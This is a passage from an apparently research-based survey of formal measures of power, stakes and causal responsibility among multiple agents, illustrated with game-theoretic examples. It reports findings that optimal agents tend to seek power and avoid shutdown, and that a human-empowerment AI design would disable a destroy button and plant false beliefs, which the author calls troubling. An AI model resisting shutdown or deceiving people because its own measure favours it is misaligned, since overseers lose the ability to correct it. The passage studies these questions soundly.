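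Preventing suffering could become more valuable if more agents in the universe agree about what is bad than about what is good. In his illustration, ten times as many agents share your view of suffering as share your vision of a good future, but their choices are on average half as closely tied to yours. Work against suffering would then become five times as valuable.

Finnveden would leave most of these questions to later generations, who will know more about what other civilisations might value. But on the evidential view, knowledge also has a downside, because a choice is no longer evidence about something the chooser already knows. He suggests it might be wise to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and we are better at it.

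## From 2021: Measures of power over many goals

An agent that wants to help strangers has to guess what they value. People face a similar problem with a machine or a rival whose aims they don't know. Some researchers deal with it by asking how well the agent could do by each goal it might have, and averaging the answers. They call the result the agent's power. If Vᵢ scores outcomes by goal i, then

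power = sum over i of P(goal i) × max over a of E[Vᵢ given a]

Stakes compare the best act with the worst for a single value, whereas power counts only the best act, for many values at once.

### One agent alone

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power for an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. A goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. Let V*(s) be the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, if each step counts γ times as much as the step before, with γ between 0 and 1. Then

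power at s = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The measure subtracts the reward at the current state s because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction turns a total over all future steps into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. At a dead end the agent stays put for ever, and its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can settle in either of two states, it will pick the better one, and its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, including many in which the agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. (Attainable utility preservation, the penalty for side effects, compares the same kind of best attainable level one goal at a time.)

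The measured power depends on which goals count. If the only goal the agent could have is to reach the dead end, the dead end gives it the most power possible.

### Other people's policies as an input

In a game, what a player can attain also depends on the other players. Turner first thought of power as the ability to get one's way against the others' best efforts, but he came to think this wasn't quite right. The version he worked out with Stavrianos in 2021 measures a player's power given the other players' policies. Each player draws a goal from a known distribution, and all of them act at once. A player's power is the best expected result she could get for each goal while the others keep to their policies, averaged over the goals she might draw. Turner compared the others' policies to the state that an agent on its own occupies, since each determines the situation the agent is in.

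Their main theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to the same number c whatever happens. In such a game the players' power adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only in equilibrium. The proof is short:

1. A player's actual policy is one of the policies she could choose, so her power is at least what she actually gets.
2. What the players actually get adds up to c, so their power adds up to at least c.
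3. The two totals are equal only if no player could do better by switching, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, c is 0.

| First player | Second player | First player's power | Second player's power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Always rock | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| At random | Always rock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| At random | At random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

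When the first player starts choosing at random, her own power stays at 1, because she could still beat a rival who always plays rock. Her rival's power falls to 0, because he can no longer exploit her. Each player's mistakes count twice in the total, once because she could correct them and once because her opponent could punish them. As players improve, each has less to gain. Stavrianos calls this power-scarcity and expects it to hold beyond games of pure conflict.

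At the other extreme, he suspects that players with identical goals would each have as much power as if the others did whatever that player wanted. That can't be true of every equilibrium. If all three villagers wanted only a mended bridge but all stayed at home, none could mend it alone. Each would then have a power of 0, instead of the 90 she would have if the others did what she wanted.

### An objection from Adam Shimi

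Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, was underwhelmed because it seemed obvious to him that when one player gets better at a constant-sum game, the others have less room to get what they want. He was also the reader who objected that this definition requires somebody to work out what the other players will do.

Turner replied that the result hadn't been obvious to him. He had expected total power to stay constant in a constant-sum game, and at first he didn't believe the theorem. He also valued having one notion of power that applies both to a single agent and to several agents together. Stavrianos added that the larger aim was to relate the scarcity of power to how far players' goals agree. Shimi conceded that equilibrium partly answers his worry, since it determines which policies to assume, and he ended up somewhat more excited about the definition.

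His worry still seems right whenever a game has several equilibria or people don't play an equilibrium. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in Terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), makes a related distinction between global measures of how well players' goals agree, which depend only on the game, and local ones, which also depend on the policies in use. Power in Stavrianos's sense is local. Penrose could measure voting power without forecasting the other votes only because he assumed that the other voters vote at random.

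### Power without stakes

Suppose Ann is equally likely to have any of the village's three values as her goal. The table gives the best level she can attain for each value and compares her power with the average of the three stakes.

| Rule for the others | Bridge | Watch | Promise | Power | Average stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 30 | 10 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Coordinated | 90 | 30 | 10 | 43.3 | 33.3 |
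| Responding, Ben sees Ann | 0 | 30 | 10 | 13.3 | 3.3 |

Ben's response removes three-quarters of Ann's average stakes but leaves her power unchanged. If she cares about the river, she can count on 30 whether or not Ben would take her place, but if he would, the 30 no longer depends on her. We still include 30 for Watch in the sum from which we calculate her power.

The same thing happens at the dead end, where the agent has a power of 1/2 but no choice. Subtracting the reward at the starting point removes the luck of that point, but not the luck of later steps. So power is a reasonable forecast of how well an agent with unknown goals will do, but a poor measure of how much depends on the agent. Stavrianos's companion post, *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, offers a separate measure of a player's impact on a single outcome, to use alongside power.

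### Two agents on a grid

Edouard Harris tested these ideas in 2022 with simulated agents on small grids. An agent alone in a maze had the most power at junctions if it gave little weight to later rewards, and near the centre of the maze if it gave them much more weight.

Harris then put two agents on a three-by-three grid, one representing a person and the other a powerful AI. Each could move one cell or stay put, and they could share a cell. For each of many pairs of goals, the person first learned the best policy while the AI moved at random. Harris then froze the person's policy and trained the AI against it, on the assumption that an AI learns so much faster than a person that the person's policy barely changes in the meantime. This also avoided having to choose among several equilibria. However, the experiments measure the person's power by what her frozen policy earns, which may be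 well below the best she could earn by adapting.

When the person and the AI had identical goals, they had equal power in every position. The person did slightly better with the AI in the centre and herself in a corner than the other way round. When their goals were independent, she did best with the AI in a corner. The correlation between their power across all positions was then about −0.5, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. This conflict disappeared only when the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2. On a larger grid with a more complicated layout, Harris found stronger effects once the agents could no longer occupy the same cell.

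Harris thought it remarkable that agents with unrelated goals came into conflict although neither could block the other. The choice of goals explains at least part of the conflict. Each goal gave a random score to every combination of the two agents' positions, so each agent cared where the other stood. Because the agents could share cells, they would have had no reason to conflict if each had cared only about its own position. The experiments show how conflict can arise between agents with unrelated goals, but not how common it is.

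### How much damage one teammate could do

Li and Dennis measure power over a single reward, because they want to know how badly a team would suffer if one member failed. The power of agent j over agent i is the amount by which j could lower i's expected reward by changing one act, with everyone following their usual policies afterwards. This resembles the stakes of j's choice for i's reward, except that it compares the worst act with what j would normally do instead of with the best act. Each agent then maximises

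task reward − λ × power of its teammates over it

where λ sets how much it will pay for safety. In one of their examples, two players can each earn 3 by relying on the other, who could reduce this to 0, or they can each play safe and earn 2 whatever happens. Relying on the other is worth 3 − 3λ, so an agent plays safe when λ is above 1/3.

The penalty applies in every situation, including those that arise only after someone has failed. If it applied only at the start, agents would become more trusting after a failure, because the one deviation the calculation allows would already have happened. Li and Dennis prove that an equilibrium always exists by constructing another game in which an adversary occasionally takes over a teammate for one step. This is much like Selten's trembling hand, except that the mistake is always the most damaging one.

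They tried two training methods in a simulated kitchen. One agent had onions and the other had tomatoes, and a wrong ingredient would spoil a soup. The fastest plan used a shared pot, which let one agent spoil the other's soup. In a second version, mixing the ingredients caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. The power figures are totals over a whole run, averaged over the two agents.

| Training | Reward, ordinary kitchen | Power, ordinary kitchen | Reward, explosive kitchen | Power, explosive kitchen |
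|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 105 | 210 | 105 | 191,000 |
| Occasional sabotage in training | 94 | 95 | 105 | 188,000 |
| Penalty at every step | 94 | 81 | 94 | 135 |

With the penalty, the agents gave up about a tenth of their reward and removed most of the danger, because each used its own pot. Training with occasional sabotage worked nearly as well in the ordinary kitchen. In the explosive kitchen, λ was only 0.0001, so the agents seldom met a saboteur in training and mostly failed to learn from it. A practical drawback of the penalty is that the designer must be able to rewind the simulation to see what a different action would have done.

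### Making people's power the goal

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose giving a machine the goal of increasing human power. The machine doesn't try to find out what people want. Heitzig and Potham argue that people's goals change and that nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour, so the machine considers a wide range of possible goals, each of which is an event the person might want to bring about. The power of one person, in bits, is

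log₂ of [sum over goals g of (chance that she achieves g)^ζ]

With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 2 × 1² = 2, or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits. The measure is therefore higher when people can rely on their options.

The chances come from a model of how people behave. People act partly from habit, and they make mistakes. Their beliefs about one another are fixed, perhaps based on social norms, and can be wrong. So people respond to one another in this model, but they don't have to be in equilibrium. They expect the machine to do the worst thing it hasn't publicly ruled out. This gives the machine a reason to make binding commitments, because people can plan better once they know how it will react. Heitzig and Potham say they didn't choose the assumption for its realism.

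To combine people's power, the machine adds up 1/X for everyone, where X is the sum inside the logarithm, and tries to keep the total low. If two people have two options each, the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the machine leaves one of them with only one option, her term rises to 1, and the total stays above 1 no matter how many options the other person gets.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham derive much of the measure from general conditions. One is that adding an unreachable goal shouldn't change a person's power. They also replace the assumption about the worst act with the assumption that people adapt to what they have seen the machine do. People can't observe the machine's policy, so they don't make a best reply to it.

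### Menus, confirmations and off-switches

Both papers work out what such a machine would do in simple situations. Suppose it chooses how many options to offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. If β measures how accurately she chooses, the best number is about

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

If a person never made mistakes in choosing, more options would always be better. But even allowing for mistakes, the formula permits long menus. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, it gives 19 options, and she would pick the one she wants only about 53 percent of the time. Raising ζ to 5 cuts the menu to five options and raises her success rate to about 83 percent. Whether the machine overwhelms people therefore depends heavily on the value of ζ its designers choose.

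The machine would also ask for confirmation. In the 2026 model, a person wants one of two acts and makes a mistake 10 percent of the time. Each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 percent. If the machine obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 89 percent. One confirmation raises it to 96 percent. A second lowers it slightly because she may fail to confirm a correct order.

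The results for off-switches are more troubling. The machine would usually let people pause it, unless it estimated they depended on it too much. In most cases it would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would lead them to a worse result. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure such behaviour is undesirable, because the machine would do this only when it increased human power by their measure. But people want a destroy button partly in case the machine's measure or its model of the world is wrong, and this reasoning assumes both are right.

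Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a machine could settle on a convenient but inaccurate model of people, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach. Their simulation evidence is also slight. In a small grid world, a robot that didn't know where a person wanted to go learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the person's way in all five training runs.

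### The bystander

That grid had only one person in it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander whom the assistant was not instructed to help. The paper measured each person's empowerment, which is how much information her acts carry about the state of the world a few steps later. Empowerment is high when different acts reliably lead to different results. The user and the bystander followed fixed policies for reaching their own goals, so neither adapted strategically to the assistant.

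Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained one kind of assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than she would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Aims at the user's empowerment | Aims at the user's inferred goal |
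|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two aims gave clearly different results only for the two most capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes her to stop it.

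Some of these losses are failures to help. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves her there because freeing her does nothing for the user. The baseline assistant moves boxes at random and would sometimes let her out, so she counts as disempowered. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, she would not count as disempowered.

In 52 percent of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, counting her empowerment equally with the user's increased it, and in the rest it made no significant difference. However, the user achieved fewer of her own goals. Heitzig and Potham's measure would also count the bystander, but it would protect whoever has the fewest options instead of adding up everyone's options equally. Someone who buys an assistant may not want either arrangement.

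## From 2023: Interventions that other agents can or cannot see

The bystander in those experiments followed the same policy whichever assistant she met, which makes sense if nobody warns her. But people who know in advance that someone will act differently can change their plans, even if they never see the act. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) builds this difference into a formal model called a causal game.

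### A diagram with two layers

The first layer of a causal game is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Its variables are chance events, decisions and payoffs, and the arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when making it. For each decision, the second layer adds a variable for the agent's decision rule, which gives the probability of each act in each situation the agent might see. An agent's policy is the set of its decision rules. Arrows in this layer show which other rules, and which facts about the game, an agent takes into account when choosing a rule.

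Hammond and colleagues usually assume that the agents play a Nash equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria, a question about it has one answer for each.

An intervention is a change made from outside the game. A post-policy intervention comes after the agents have chosen their policies, so the policies stay the same. Agents know about a pre-policy intervention before they choose, so they can adapt. The distinction concerns what agents know when they choose their policies, not who moves first.

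### Sending Ann home

Suppose Ben can't see where Ann goes, and the mayor orders her to stay at home. If the order comes after everyone has made plans, and nobody else hears of it, Ben stays at home as usual and Watch drops from 30 to 0. If the mayor announces the order the night before, Ben knows the river will be empty, so he goes there himself and Watch stays at 30.

The same happens if the mayor sends Ann to the bridge. The stakes for Watch are therefore 30 if the interventions are post-policy, the same as when the others were held fixed, and 0 if they are pre-policy, the same as when the others responded. One model now covers both rules, which differ only in the type of intervention.

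The match is exact only because Ben can't see Ann. The table shows the level of Watch after the order in each case.

| | Ben cannot see Ann | Ben can see Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Ben has not heard of the order | 0 | 30 |
| Ben heard of it beforehand | 30 | 30 |

If Ben can see Ann but hasn't heard of the order, his act changes even though his policy stays the same, because his policy is to cover the river when no one else does. To hold his act fixed as well, we would need a second intervention that keeps him at home.

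The coordinated rule also fits into the model, though less neatly. We could change Ben's and Cal's motives before they choose, so that each wants only what is best for Bridge. If Ann then goes to the bridge, Ben and Cal might still either both join her or both stay at home. The coordinated rule picks the better of these equilibria.

### Graduates the firm did not expect

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the distinction with the job market described earlier, in which a firm's hiring algorithm can see whether applicants have a degree but not whether they are hard-working. Half of the applicants are hard-working. A job is worth 5 to a worker, and going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

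Suppose the government sends everyone to university, or sends half of them, chosen by lottery. The table gives a worker's expected payoff. Hammond and colleagues work out the top left and bottom right entries, and the other two follow from the same payoffs.

| Who goes to university | The firm doesn't know | The firm knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Half, by lottery | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |

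The ranges on the left are wide because in some equilibria nobody goes to university. The firm then never meets a graduate, and its policy might be to reject them all. If the firm knows what the government is doing, it has to plan for real graduates. They are as likely to be hard-working as anyone else, so it hires them.

The model can also be used to answer the evidential question. In one equilibrium, no lazy worker goes to university, and the firm hires every graduate. Learning that a worker went to university then implies an expected payoff of 4, while forcing a worker to go gives only 3.5, because that worker may be lazy.

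Counterfactual questions raise a further problem when people would have known about the change. They would have chosen new policies, and the equilibrium they actually played may or may not help predict the new one. Hammond and colleagues mostly recompute everyone's policy. They acknowledge that this can discard evidence, and describe an alternative that keeps every policy the change could not have affected.

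### When only some people know

In many real cases, some people know about a change and others don't. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) extend the model to cover any pattern of knowledge. They arrange the changes in a sequence so that each agent's knowledge matches the game at some stage. At each stage they solve the game, fix the policies of the agents who will learn nothing more, and make the next change. The sequence can include undoing an earlier change, which represents an agent with a false belief. The calculation is generally intractable for large games.

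Suppose Cal has Ben's motives, nobody can see anyone else, and the mayor tells only Ben that Ann is staying at home. Cal stays at home as usual. If Ben knows that Cal hasn't heard, he goes to the river and Watch stays at 30. If the mayor tells both of them, each has a reason to leave the job to the other, so in one equilibrium, as before, there is a small chance that neither goes. The worst case is that only Ben has heard but he thinks Cal has too. He may then stay at home because he expects Cal to go, and nobody would be at the river.

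Mishra and colleagues show how a reward can backfire for a similar reason. Alice and Bob face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets one year in prison if both co-operate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other gets five years. The authorities then decide to free both prisoners if both co-operate, but tell only Alice. She now sees two equilibria, both co-operating and both defecting, while Bob sees only the second and defects. If Alice is equally likely to choose either act, their expected total prison time rises from 4 years to 4.5.

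This result holds only if Alice doesn't realise that Bob hasn't heard about the reward. If she did, she would expect him to defect and would defect too. A model of who knows about an intervention therefore also needs to include what people believe about one another's knowledge.

An agent can also make its own policy known, which Mishra and colleagues treat as an intervention on that policy. In one of their examples, a player gets 2 without a commitment. If she publicly commits to an act that would otherwise be worse for her, the other player changes his reply and she gets 3.

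Ann could do the same if she wanted the sum of the three values to be as high as possible and Ben couldn't see her. Going to the river gives a total of 30, and staying at home without telling anyone gives 10. If she tells Ben beforehand that she will stay at home, and he believes her, he goes to the river and the total is 40. But with her original motives she would prefer the river, by 31 to 30, so an announcement might not be enough unless she could bind herself to it.

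### Effects that run through other agents

An act may have a large effect mainly because of how other people react to it. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, consider a hospital where an AI system recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. Suppose the AI recommends treatment C and the patient dies, but would have lived if the AI had recommended E. This doesn't show that E is the better treatment. The patient might have lived only because the clinician would have overridden E with something else.

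To measure the part of the effect that runs through the clinician, they compare three courses of events:

1. The AI recommends E, and it and the clinician react as they naturally would.
2. The AI recommends C, and everything happens as it actually did.
3. The AI recommends C and makes the same later recommendations as it actually did, but the clinician acts as she would have in the first case.

The clinician-specific effect is the outcome in the third case minus the outcome in the second. An older method traces effects along chosen arrows of the causal diagram and compares only two cases. It can miss a clinician who ignores the recommendations but takes over whenever the patient is in danger, because a different treatment would change how often that happens.

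The researchers tested the measure in a simulation where the two agents had to keep a patient with sepsis alive for 20 rounds or get the patient discharged sooner. They picked out 9,197 single changes to failed treatments, each of which would have given at least an 80 percent chance of success. Even when the clinician had a good deal of trust in the AI, the clinician's reactions often accounted for most of the effect. For nearly 40 percent of the changes to the AI's recommendations, the clinician-specific effect was above 75 percentage points.

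### Splitting the total

In later work, Triantafyllou and colleagues divided the whole effect of an act into two parts. Suppose the agent did a, and m is everything that all the agents did afterwards. If the agent had done a′ instead, they would have done m′. Write Y(a, m) for the expected outcome, given what actually happened. Then

total effect = Y(a′, m′) − Y(a, m)

part through the agents = Y(a, m′) − Y(a, m)

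part through the environment = Y(a′, m′) − Y(a, m′)

The two parts always add up to the total, because Y(a, m′) cancels out. For the sepsis override from the first section, the agents' part is 37 percentage points and the environment's part is 45.

They then use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part of the effect among individual agents, setting each group's value to the effect that runs through that group alone. For the same override, the AI's later recommendations account for about 26 percent of the total effect and the clinician's later acts for about 19 percent. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician should bear only 73.5 percent of the blame if nobody could expect the clinician to foresee how the AI would react.

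In a larger test on 8,728 changes in the same kind of simulation, the sum of the separate effects through the clinician and through the AI differed from their combined effect by as much as 95 percent. The Shapley shares always added up to the combined effect. The clinician's share fell to zero as trust in the AI became complete, as it should, since a clinician who never overrides the AI has no influence on the treatment.

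Another experiment exposed a weakness in the calculation. A language model instructed two simulated robots to collect and deliver objects. When the researchers made one robot pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the language model sent that robot to a different place. Yet the language model's share of the effect was zero, because the calculation sets the robots' movements directly and changing an instruction then has no further effect. For the same reason, the calculation would assign no blame to a manager who only gave orders.

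### Which change comes first

The division into two parts also depends on the order of the changes. Suppose Ben can see Ann, and she stays at home instead of going to the river. He takes her place, so the total effect on Watch is 0.

| Order of the changes | Through Ann's act | Through Ben's act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's act first | −30 | +30 | 0 |
| Ben's act first | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we move Ann first, the river is unwatched until Ben gets there. If we move Ben first, he adds nothing because Ann is already watching, and she can then leave without any loss. Triantafyllou and colleagues change the other agents' acts first, so their method gives two zeros and does not show that Ben made up for Ann's absence.

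The method gives a different answer if we start from a day when Ann was at home and Ben was at the river, and ask what would have happened if Ann had gone to the river. The two days being compared are the same, but the two parts are now −30 from moving Ben home first and +30 from then moving Ann to the river.

In Bridge, the order in which we move the villagers can determine who gets all the credit. Suppose they all want the bridge mended, and Ben and Cal would join Ann if she went. If we move Ben and Cal first, nothing happens until Ann arrives, so the whole 90 is credited to her act. If we move Ann first, the whole 90 is credited to Ben and Cal's acts.

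Averaging the two orders would give Ann −15 and Ben +15 for Watch in the first case. The Shapley value averages in this way for the agents' part, and there seems to be no strong reason to use it there but not for the first division. But an average is a convention for sharing out an effect, and Ann can learn what difference her choice makes only from the total.

### What the data leave open

Estimating any of these effects requires more than a record of what people did. Suppose half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The same patients might recover either way, or the drug might cure everyone who would otherwise stay ill and prevent everyone else from recovering. An ordinary trial would give the same results in both cases, even though what would have happened to a particular patient if treated differently would be very different.

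Triantafyllou and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the chance factors behind different events are independent. They also assume noise monotonicity, which means that the possible results of each event have an order in which better luck never leads to a lower result, whatever the circumstances. In the drug example, the luckier half of patients would then recover with or without the drug. Under these assumptions, the observed probabilities and the chosen orders determine the effects. But the data can't show that the assumptions are false, because a model that satisfies them can reproduce any set of probabilities in this kind of problem.

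Many acts, unlike recovery, have no obvious order. In the researchers' test, six simulated agents could move up, down or straight ahead through a network. Small errors in the agents' estimated policies did little harm, but assuming the wrong order of moves could make the estimates much worse.

*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), which covers single-agent problems, starts from the observation that the causal model is rarely known. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest calculating upper and lower bounds when their assumptions fail. Reporting bounds seems more honest than reporting a single figure, although the shares might then no longer add up to the total.

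### Causes when everyone moves at once

Some researchers ask only whether an act caused an outcome, without measuring how much. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) turn a causal model into a game. They prove that, in the simplest kind of causation, a group's acts caused an outcome if the group could have prevented it while everyone else behaved as the model prescribes, provided the group has no unnecessary members.

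In their example, a car has a distracted driver and an obstacle ahead. A detector signals to a driving assistant, which brakes. The detector is a cause of the car's safety, because without the signal the assistant would have driven on. If we held the assistant's act fixed instead of its policy, it would brake even without the signal, and the detector would seem irrelevant.

Responsibility is harder to measure when an outcome has more than enough causes. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) describes two agents that close in on a third from opposite sides and leave it no room to move. Each gets a score of zero because the other would have hit it anyway. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) considers factories that choose where to dump a pollutant without knowing one another's choices. It concludes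 that simultaneous choice is probably the worst arrangement for holding individual factories responsible.

Kerkhove and colleagues' definition counts Parfit's two gunmen as a cause together, but not individually. This matches Parfit's rule of counting the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (2026), Karimian, Khan and Lespérance instead look for the smallest set of acts that was enough to bring about the outcome. They replace people's moves with waiting and check whether the outcome still happens.

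| Case | Smallest groups that could have prevented it | Smallest groups whose acts were enough |
|---|---|---|
| Two gunmen, either shot kills | Both together | Either one |
| Seven votes in favour, six needed | Any two of the seven | Any six of the seven |

Both approaches avoid the conclusion that nobody caused the death. The second lets us call each gunman a cause in his own right, which fits ordinary speech better. But neither gives a number for how much each person's choice mattered. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) aim to provide one by asking what would happen if an agent acted differently and dividing responsibility fairly among the agents.

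Karimian and colleagues also separate causing an outcome from being able to prevent it. In their example, two killers each put half a lethal dose in a drink, and an unsuspecting waiter serves it. If she hadn't served it, one of the killers would have. A guard could have stepped in but did nothing.

| Who | Helped to cause the attempted murder | Could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The two killers together | yes | yes |
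| The waiter | yes | no |
| The guard | no | yes |

The waiter couldn't have prevented the crime because the killer's policy was to serve the drink if she didn't. Ann is in the same position at the river when Ben can see her. Her presence causes the river to be watched, but she couldn't have left it unwatched by staying away. The bridge is the opposite case, since the three villagers together could have mended it, but Ben and Cal did not cause it to stay broken by staying at home, because doing nothing is never a cause in this logic.
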